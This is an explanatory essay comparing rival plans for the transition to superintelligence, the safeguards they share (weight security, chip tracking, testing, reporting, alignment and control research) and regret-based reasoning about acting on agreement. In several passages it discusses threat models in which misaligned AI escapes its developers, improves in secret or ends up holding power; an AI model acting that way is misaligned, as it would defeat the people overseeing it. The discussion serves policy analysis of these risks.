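# Measures that rival plans for the transition to superintelligence have in common

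## The rival plans and what each assumes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No one has built it, but the leading AI companies openly aim to build systems smarter than people. Since 2023, researchers, officials and entrepreneurs have published transition plans, which are proposals for how a country or the whole world should get from present AI to superintelligence, or avoid building it. The plans contradict one another on basic matters, including whether superintelligence is possible. Yet many include some of the same preparations, which raises the question of whether those preparations are worth making whichever plan turns out to be right.

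Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and also the research into how to do so. Alignment is hard because developers train a model on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which nobody can yet read reliably for goals or intentions. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

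Training and running AI takes computing power (compute), which in practice means specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Few firms design these chips and few factories can make them, so governments can hope to count and limit compute, which they cannot do with ideas. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out.

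Eight texts show the range of plans. They fall into five groups: halt, managed slowdown, deterrence, race, and diffusion or resilience.

### Halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked mainly on technical alignment research until 2023 and then turned towards policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of its governance team, proposed a two-stage plan. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand. Later they would probably use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. The moratorium would last until researchers had good reason to think they could proceed safely, which might take decades.

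Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the FLOP used in each training run and restricts dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications they already use. Since the parties would not trust one another, the draft relies heavily on tracking chips to verify compliance.

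The case for a halt depends on the claim that superintelligence built with methods like today's would escape human control and probably cause human extinction. A reader who thinks this very unlikely has little reason to accept decades of delay. A halt would also work only if training continues to require large numbers of traceable chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the strategy paper, which describes the world as of April 2026, concedes that chip controls would become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act. MIRI still regards a global halt as the only sufficient response, but would start with the Off Switch if a halt is politically impossible for now.

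### Managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, on 9 July 2026. The group's earlier *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a race between companies ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen described the aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

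In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story but did not sign it, explains how the deal works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side may inspect. Companies then train new models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. They keep the systems at that level in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

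Companies must also make their AI research public, though not their model weights. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes another safeguard, called mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its chips before the other could seize them.

Plan A needs the deal to hold for about a decade and does not expect it to hold for much longer. Its estimates about cheating suggest a similar limit. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous system. Both figures come from modelling, because no inspection regime of this kind exists. The plan also needs AI systems that match top human experts to stay confined and do honest research on alignment,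 even if nobody has yet fully aligned them.

The group has revised its views on timing since July. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that American regulation might have to come before an international deal, which reverses the scenario's order. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically.

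A deal in 2029 would come too late on that forecast. The group's ideal is now an industry-wide pause, followed by the international agreement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add a stopgap in which companies disclose how they use their compute, auditors check the figures, and a cap limits the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would provide an extra year. The economics of the forecast are still disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured the automation of AI research, which is no evidence of how quickly such systems would surpass experts in other fields.

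### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want to prevent any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They expect that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance, at first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by striking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the model of nuclear deterrence. Their plan also includes efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive.

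Deterrence works only if states can see and damage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while advanced training takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. They also note that security has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and interfere with the projects. MIRI adds that sabotage could lead to war, and that countries which had given up on strategic advantage might still build dangerous systems for profit.

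### Race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Though now a historical document, it remains the best-known argument for an American race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and the US government to take charge of AI development soon afterwards. He wanted the United States to reach superintelligence far enough ahead of China that it could use some of its lead to work on safety.

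The argument assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that researchers can solve alignment while the lead lasts, largely by having AI systems do the research. Barnett and Scher, who call this course the US National Project, list other conditions for success. For example, the project would have to avoid a war with the countries it was trying to outrun, and the officials in charge would have to refrain from seizing power.

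The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 belongs in the same group, but its aim is American dominance in AI as an industry and a military technology. It relies mainly on lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supply, and exports of American AI to allies. It assumes that the country with the leading AI industry will set the world's standards and collect most of the gains. The plan was not intended to manage superintelligence, and it does not explain how anyone would control it.

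### Diffusion and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They grant that AI methods improve quickly, but they expect firms and public bodies to take decades to build useful products on those methods and reorganise work around them, which leaves time for ordinary regulation. They want to make society better able to absorb misuse and accidents, which they call resilience, and they oppose drastic measures to keep AI in few hands. Their position depends on adoption staying slow and on people keeping control of powerful systems by familiar means such as audits and limits on access. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean the effects would be small.

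Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. He argued that people should speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, instead of slowing technology in general. MIRI's summary describes d/acc as the development of advanced military weapons for defence, which is much narrower than what Buterin proposed. The plan depends on defence keeping pace with attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can, because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. Buterin moved some way towards them in a January 2025 sequel, which proposed a "soft pause", a temporary cut in the world's available compute, if milder rules proved too weak.

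*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, fits the group only loosely. They accept the claim, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject, that AI may soon automate research and compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They want institutions to be ready for the many problems that would arrive together, from new weapons to the moral status of digital minds. They recommend early preparation in many areas, without choosing either a halt or a race. This assumes that some decisions will have to be made before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to help with them. A later Forethought paper, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), bears more directly on the race. It argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times the AI compute, not a few months'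 lead in research, so the US might lose little by slowing down.

### Where the plans collide

MIRI, which wants to halt, and Aschenbrenner, who wants to race, are the furthest apart on policy, but both expect superintelligence soon and think it will decide who holds power. They disagree about whether a lead of a few months or years could be enough time to solve alignment. MIRI thinks it could not, and concludes that even if America won the race, the AI systems would sooner or later end up with the power.

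The deterrence and race plans make conflicting assumptions about how rivals would respond. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project to beat China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think an open attempt to do so would provoke sabotage.

Plan A and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about whether there is a transition to plan for. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sees "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who do not. A reply under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* attributes almost all of a similar dispute to the same difference. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that anyone who does not should oppose Plan A and everything like it. More detail in the plan would not settle this disagreement, which is about what AI can become.

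MIRI and the AI Futures Project are much closer, and both want a deal between Washington and Beijing. They disagree about how long such a deal would last. The AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown Plan S and expects even a well-run one to collapse into another race, plausibly within a decade or so. It says people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and early scaling of AI would be unhelpful or too risky. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo himself says alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Nate Soares of MIRI expects humans and AIs working on alignment together to converge on wrong answers, and thinks people would then push ahead when they ought to back off.

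They also disagree about secrecy. MIRI would restrict the publication of discoveries that let someone build superintelligence with far less compute. Plan A would require companies to publish their research so that other countries can see what they are doing. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, treats a ban much like MIRI's on compute-intensive AI research as an alternative to this openness. The scenario itself includes about six months of such a ban in 2029.

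Barnett and Scher rated four courses of action on how much of each kind of danger they carry. Their "light touch" course is close to present policy, with governments leaving most decisions to companies. "Lock-in" means that harmful rule or harmful values become permanent.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
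| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt and acknowledge that they may have misrepresented other writers' positions. The column on loss of control follows largely from their pessimism about alignment. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would fill it in differently, and might then give more weight to the drawbacks that Barnett and Scher list for a halt: it is difficult to carry out and it delays the benefits of AI.

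Some of the rival plans could follow one another. Soares thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down development. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) would work for a global pause but keep a fallback ready. In the fallback, the more safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they have to work on alignment. Alexander complains that some advocates of a pause would ruin the fallback to make a pause very slightly more likely.

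### Full plans and partial ones

Plan A comes closest to a full plan, covering the period from the present to superintelligence and some way beyond. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) observes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth, which makes hidden contradictions in the others harder to find. Larsen is an interested party, but the observation is fair to most of the texts. *Situational Awareness* describes a scenario up to the arrival of superintelligence but says less about what follows. MIRI has a draft treaty, but Barnett and Scher describe the halt as "not a complete strategy" because it leaves open how development would safely resume. *Superintelligence Strategy* explains how states might hold one another back but gives less detail on how the standoff ends.

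The other four are only partly plans for the transition. The Action Plan is an industrial and security programme, d/acc is a principle for choosing which technologies to build, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an agenda of preparations. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a full approach to AI policy, but they do not believe in the transition that the other plans are meant to manage. If one of these four omits a measure, that may be only because the measure fell outside its subject. Agreement can also mislead, because the White House can ask for the same measure as MIRI without having superintelligence in mind.

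## How far the plans agree

Six measures recur often enough in the eight texts to be worth checking in all of them:

- Weight security: protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- Chip tracking: finding out where advanced AI chips are, or controlling how their owners use them.
- Government testing: giving public bodies the staff and access to evaluate AI models.
- Reporting duties: obliging developers to disclose their research, safety measures or accidents.
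- Emergency preparation: getting ready in advance for a disaster that AI causes or makes worse.
- Alignment research, which here includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do).

"Asks" means the authors recommend the measure, want a government to explore it, or call for research on how to do it. "On conditions" means they want it only in circumstances that do not yet exist, such as a halt. "Silent" means they never mention it. "Doubts" means they question whether it would work or whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and "opposes" means they argue against it. A dash means the cell is unrated, which differs from "silent" because "silent" is a claim about the whole text.

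| Plan | Weight security | Chip tracking | Government testing | Reporting duties | Emergency preparation | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | On conditions |
| Plan A | Asks | Asks | – | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Asks | Asks | – | – | – | – |
| Situational Awareness | Asks | – | – | – | – | Asks |
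| White House Action Plan | Asks | Asks | Asks | Silent | Asks | Asks |
| AI as Normal Technology | – | Doubts | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| d/acc | – | On conditions | – | – | Asks | – |
| Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion | – | – | – | – | Asks | – |

The first row follows Barnett and Scher. The White House row follows the unofficial copy of the plan in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). For Narayanan and Kapoor, the marks on testing, reporting and alignment come from a later essay, described below, that they wrote with their opponents. They wrote it to find agreement, so it probably shows more agreement than their own work would.

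Of the 48 cells, 29 are rated: 25 "asks", two "on conditions", one "silent", one "doubts" and no "opposes". Six plans ask for emergency preparation, five for weight security, four each for chip tracking and alignment research, and three each for government testing and reporting duties. These totals can't be used to rank the measures by support, because five cells are unrated for government testing and four for reporting duties.

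The comparison between the halt and the White House plan is more informative because both rows are complete. Barnett and Scher think the present course has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, while the White House wants American companies to move faster along it. Yet both ask for weight security, chip tracking, government testing and emergency preparation. They differ on reporting, where the White House encourages sharing information about vulnerabilities but places no duty on developers. They also differ on alignment research, which Barnett and Scher want to continue for as long as necessary under a halt.

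Some of this agreement comes from how the table is built, because its six columns are measures that several plans were already known to share. A column for a legal cap on the size of training runs would show MIRI and the White House disagreeing, and one for compulsory publication of AI research would show MIRI and Plan A disagreeing.

The definition of "asks" is also broad. Barnett and Scher's paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, and its questions on weight security, incident reporting and emergency plans are mainly about how to do them well. A stricter definition would remove the paper's marks for these three measures and lower the total to 22.

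Emergency preparation appears in the most plans, partly because it is defined the most broadly. Barnett and Scher want plans for shutting down an AI system that has escaped from its developers. Buterin has vaccines and air filtration in mind. Plan A counts because it recommends substantial defences against biological weapons, in a passage that the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*.

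The marks also don't show what each group would sacrifice for a measure. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. The White House wants to locate chips to protect that lead.

### The joint essay

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month that Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*. Readers saw the two as opposite poles of the debate. That July the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop attended by Kapoor, Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants tried to find points about the near term on which the two sides strongly disagreed,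 and were surprised that they could not.

Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations at the workshop and elsewhere, and the authors on both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result was Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Five of its eleven points are about how AI is likely to develop. The other six are about policy:

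1. Alignment is unsolved. Society should invest in research on it, but should also treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if the research fails.
2. Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
3. Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection.
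4. Governments should build the expertise to follow the AI industry. They can also help to evaluate models, especially where national security is involved.
5. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, although nobody should force it into everything as fast as possible.
6. A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems out of public view, would be dangerous, and governments should look out for one.

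The signatories describe many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world". Of the six measures in the table, their list includes alignment research, reporting duties and government testing. They touch on emergency preparation only by remarking that defenders may use AI to respond better to threats such as cyberattacks. The essay does not mention weight security or chip tracking, the two measures that the halt, Plan A, the deterrence plan and the White House all call for. The list of shared measures therefore depends on which plans one compares.

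The two sides give different weight to some measures they both support. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one useful safeguard among several. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but predicts that the other safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would leave alignment as the one that matters most. Both positions justify funding some alignment research, but they could lead to very different answers about how much to spend and whether to delay a powerful system until the research succeeds.

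Agreement on the sixth point is firmer, because it does not depend on whether the signatories expect an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold back AI systems that improve themselves. They still think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, since outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response. They and their opponents want the same information to reach the public quickly: trends in capability, the rules companies try to instil in their models, the techniques companies use for alignment and control, and safety incidents.

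The agreement also covers only the near term. The workshop looked only for near-term disagreements, and the participants say they "wildly" disagree about the long run. The ban on AI control of critical systems applies to current AI. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side says it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans is in use within a decade. The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. If that happens near the early end of that range, the two sides will agree only for a short time.

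### The submissions to the White House

Before publishing its Action Plan, the White House asked the public for suggestions and received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used AI to extract the individual recommendations and put them in a searchable database. It published its findings in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

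Individuals sent 9,313 of the submissions. More than 90% of these were very short, negative in tone and without a substantive proposal, and about 95% dealt with copyright, often with its effects on artists. IFP focused on 721 submissions from organisations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations, and labelled each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics. The table shows the four topics closest to the shared measures, with infrastructure for comparison.

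| Topic | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits for power supply, federal land for data centres |
| Security | 721 | Research on weight security, security standards for leading AI companies |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard tests, incident reporting, interpretability research, government responses planned in advance |
| Basic science | 462 | Research on making AI models reliable and explainable |
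| Export controls | 194 | Location features on chips, more money for enforcement |

(The match between 721 security recommendations and 721 organisations appears to be a coincidence.)

All six shared measures appear in the database, so interest in them extends beyond the few people who write about superintelligence. The figures do not show how many organisations support each measure, because submissions contained between six and seven recommendations on average, and a long one could add several to the same topic. Adding the topics together would also count some proposals twice, because a single recommendation can carry several labels.

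A topic can also contain opposing proposals. Most of the 194 recommendations on export controls supported stronger or more effective controls, but many called for simpler licensing and less harm to American companies. The labels give only a recommendation's subject, so a reader has to open the database to see its position. Since IFP gives no error rate for the AI extraction, small differences between topics mean little.

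The topics also varied with the kind of organisation. Think tanks tended to write about security and export controls. The companies building the most advanced AI tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement, and they avoided discussing evidence of risks. So although there are hundreds of proposals for testing and incident reporting, the companies that would have to do the reporting may have little interest in them.

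How often commenters requested a measure was a poor guide to whether the White House adopted it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analysed the comments from 755 organisations, public bodies and academics. It found that calls for AI education and for more data centres and energy were common, and that the Action Plan included both. Copyright, a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI were also among the most common requests, but the plan gave no guidance on any of them. The White House went further on export controls than the commenters had asked. Its support for chip tracking seems to come more from its own view of competition with China than from a consensus among commenters.

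### RAND's search for a shared goal

The joint essay lists actions that people with different expectations can support. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the research organisation RAND in March, start from what any good outcome would require. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work.) They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs two things that depend on each other. One is a way for people and AI systems to coexist that leaves people a meaningful say over their lives. The other is a global security architecture that keeps relations between rival powers stable enough to build that coexistence.

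In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese version of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yuan describes its central ideas as agency and optionality, meaning that humanity should keep the power to direct its own future and more than one future to choose from. The paper's case for cooperation is that the United States and China, despite their differences, share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

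This agreement is much more general than agreement on a list of measures. MIRI could say that a halt provides the necessary stability, the AI Futures Project could say the same of Plan A, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could say it of mutual deterrence, so sharing that goal does not settle which plan to choose. Predd and colleagues hope to turn a polarised debate towards developing concrete strategies, and a treaty, a managed slowdown and a standoff would all still be candidates.

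The goal does count against Aschenbrenner's race. If the winner gains a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a victory by either America or China would end the other's self-determination. A government that expected to win might still prefer the race. The shared interest is strongest when neither side is confident of winning, or when both fear that the AI systems themselves would end up in control.

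Uncertainty about dates seems to be less of an obstacle. At a meeting described in FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), participants disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. Several pointed out that the dates experts forecast had moved closer over time, which strengthened the case for planning early. Panellists also thought American strategy had to take China into account, but warned against treating the competition as a simple race.

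## When agreement is a reason to act

People who disagree about superintelligence often argue that they can go ahead with the measures they all support and settle the rest later. The signatories of the joint essay reasoned this way when they called many of their shared proposals sensible in any future. To get from "rival plans agree on this measure" to "this measure is safe to carry out now", one needs four premises:

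1. The plans mean the same measure.
2. The measure helps, or at least does no harm, in each future the plans expect.
3. The planners' errors are independent.
4. Together, the plans cover the futures that matter.

Planners who use one name for two different measures have not agreed on anything. Agreement is a reason to act if the planners mean the same measure, the measure is harmless in every future they expect, and the real future is one of those.

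Independence matters because nobody can measure how a policy performs in a future that has not happened. The main evidence that a measure does no harm is that the planners think so. Their agreement strengthens that evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. If eight planners all relied on the same mistaken view of how well governments keep secrets, their agreement would be little more evidence than one planner's opinion.

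### Four standards for a measure

A measure can meet any of four standards, which are easy to confuse:

- Endorsed by all: every plan asks for the measure. This is a fact about the planners' opinions, not about what the measure would do.
- Robust: the measure leaves things better than doing nothing in every future under consideration.
- Low-regret: the measure costs little if the danger it prepares for never comes. Policymakers also call this "no-regrets".
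- Least maximum regret: regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the future that actually occurs. Each option has a largest regret, in whichever future it falls furthest short. The option with the smallest such figure meets this standard.

Economists and statisticians call the last rule minimax regret. It goes back to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951).

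The modern literature on robustness deals with deep uncertainty. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), say this exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how much different outcomes matter, or how outside conditions will change. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a method for such cases at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to generate a large and varied set of plausible futures. They look for a near-term policy that performs reasonably well across the set, then search for futures in which it fails. The policies that pass this test are often adaptive, meaning their designers expect to revise them as information arrives.

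Lempert, Popper and Bankes use "robust" in a stricter sense than the one in the list. For them, a robust policy must perform well compared with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing, and by the standards of people with different values.

### A worked example

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each score shows how much better or worse a measure is than doing nothing. The last column uses a probability of 0.7 for the future in which alignment is very hard and 0.15 for each of the others.

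| Measure | Alignment very hard | Rivals racing | Slow diffusion | Average at equal odds | Largest regret | Average at 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2.55 |
| Strict secrecy | −2 | 6 | −1 | 1 | 12 | −0.65 |
| A halt | 10 | −4 | −8 | −0.67 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The best available scores in the three futures are 10, 6 and 1. Testing falls short of them by 7, 4 and 0, so its largest regret is 7. Secrecy falls short by 12, 0 and 2, and a halt falls short by 0, 10 and 9.

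Testing is the only robust measure in the table. It also has the best average if the scenarios are equally likely, and the smallest maximum regret. Many people would call secrecy low-regret, because it loses only 1 if AI spreads slowly and the danger never comes. But it isn't robust, since it does harm if alignment is very hard, perhaps because outside researchers can no longer check the companies' work.

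The ranking changes once someone has a firm view about the future. At a probability of 0.7 for very hard alignment, the average value of a halt is about twice that of testing. If the other two futures are equally likely, a halt overtakes testing at a probability of about 0.52. A person who is 60% sure that alignment is very hard can therefore agree that testing helps and still think a halt is more important.

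A measure can also be harmless in every future and still be far from enough. Suppose that if alignment is very hard, doing nothing would lead to human extinction, and only a measure scoring 8 or more would prevent it. Testing, with a score of 3, would leave people better informed but would not prevent extinction. It would still be robust in the sense of improving on doing nothing, but it would fail RAND's stricter test because a halt does so much better in that future.

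Regret also depends on which options are on the list. With the halt included, secrecy has a larger maximum regret than doing nothing (12 against 10). If a government rules out the halt as politically impossible, the best score for very hard alignment drops to 3, and the maximum regrets become 5 for secrecy and 6 for doing nothing. Secrecy now ranks ahead of doing nothing, although its own scores haven't changed. Anyone who says that a measure minimises regret should therefore name the alternatives it was compared with.

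Results like these also occur outside toy examples. McPhail and colleagues examined decisions about Adelaide's water supply, the operation of Lake Como and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on the Rhine. They found different measures of robustness could rank the same options differently, depending on the level of risk aversion built into each measure and whether it uses regret or absolute performance.

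Governments can also combine the measures, which the example has so far treated as alternatives. If the scores can be added together, testing improves every other policy. A halt with testing, for instance, scores 13, −2 and −7, which is better than a halt alone in all three futures. This is the best argument for acting on agreement, since MIRI and its opponents could build testing capacity together without deciding whether to halt. The argument holds as long as testing does not use up money or political attention that a more important measure needs.

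Combining measures can also hide a harmful one. The combination of testing and secrecy scores 1, 8 and 0 in the three futures, so it is never worse than doing nothing, even though secrecy alone does harm in two of them. A government that wanted robust measures would have to judge each one separately.

### What a planner's endorsement covers

Planners seldom assess a measure in all the futures their rivals expect. MIRI mainly considers what a measure would do if alignment is very hard, Aschenbrenner what it would do in a race with China, and Narayanan and Kapoor what it would do if AI spreads slowly. If all of them endorse testing, we have one judgement about each of three futures, with little cross-checking. If each judgement has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73%.

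Planners also tend to assume that their own side will run the measure. The White House wants to locate chips to protect an American lead, and MIRI wants to locate them to enforce a halt. Neither has endorsed a chip registry run by the other. Whether a measure scores above or below zero may depend on who runs it. For example, a government might use its testing agency to punish companies that refuse to cooperate with it politically, and testing might then score −5. The table has no column for that future, so testing looks harmless. The scores also depend on whose interests they measure. Secrecy that scores 6 for an American planner in a race could be a loss for a Chinese one.

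The number of possible columns is very large. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertain features of AI development, such as its speed and which region leads. The possible values of these features combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four, so the four are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts.

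Lempert, Popper and Bankes warn that their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures is not diverse enough. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at the start and remove them later if they prove implausible. The published transition plans instead cover the futures their writers found likely or frightening, and nobody has searched systematically for the ones they missed.

Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely, and appealing to agreement was supposed to avoid that dispute.

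### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a detailed case for preparing before the dispute is settled. They work at the Institute for Law & AI and published the essay in April. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may well arrive within ten years.
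2. Its capabilities, benefits and risks, and the best ways to manage them, are profoundly uncertain.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They leave the case that transformative AI is possible to other writers. From the four assumptions they argue for option value, the value of keeping a later choice open until more is known. In the invented scores, a government that must commit now, when the futures are equally likely, can do no better than testing, which averages 2. A government that could wait until it knew which future it was in would choose the best measure each time and average 5.67. The ability to wait and choose well is therefore worth up to 3.67. The fourth assumption explains why a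 government has to start investing in that ability now.

The calculation assumes that every option stays open during the wait, but MIRI's warning about chip controls suggests that a halt may not. If a halt is no longer possible by the time the government learns that alignment is very hard, the government's best scores are 3, 6 and 1. The average drops to 3.33, and the value of waiting drops to 1.33. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and grave dangers are appearing, but they do not say how a government would recognise that moment early enough. A reader of the shorter version by Bullock (2026) similarly replied that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option.

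Winter and Bullock recommend measures such as reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, faster hiring of experts, and better security for model weights and algorithmic secrets (knowledge of how to train and improve models). They expect these measures to have negligible effects on innovation, so the main downside is the cost to taxpayers. Their "radical" proposal is that governments should spend almost without limit. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the expense many times over.

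That argument works only if a measure that fails does nothing worse than waste resources. If a measure had a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit and harm would cancel out, however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock make much the same point against people who would restrict AI because it might cause a catastrophe, replying that authoritarian states would continue the research and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also warn governments against counterproductive measures. Their case for nearly unlimited spending therefore depends on the claim that their own measures do no harm.

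Winter and Bullock argue against the libertarian view that AI should be left to the market, though they agree that governments have often regulated new technologies badly. They cite nuclear power as a case where excessive rules probably caused many deaths through air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be comparable. If some regulation is inevitable, companies too should want the government to be prepared, because an unprepared one might react to a crisis with harsh rules that do not even protect the public.

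A related worry is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians to prevent this, and point out that most of their measures provide information and staff, not the power to forbid things. They did consider what the wrong people might do with broader emergency powers, and left those powers out for that reason. As a warning, they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused such powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

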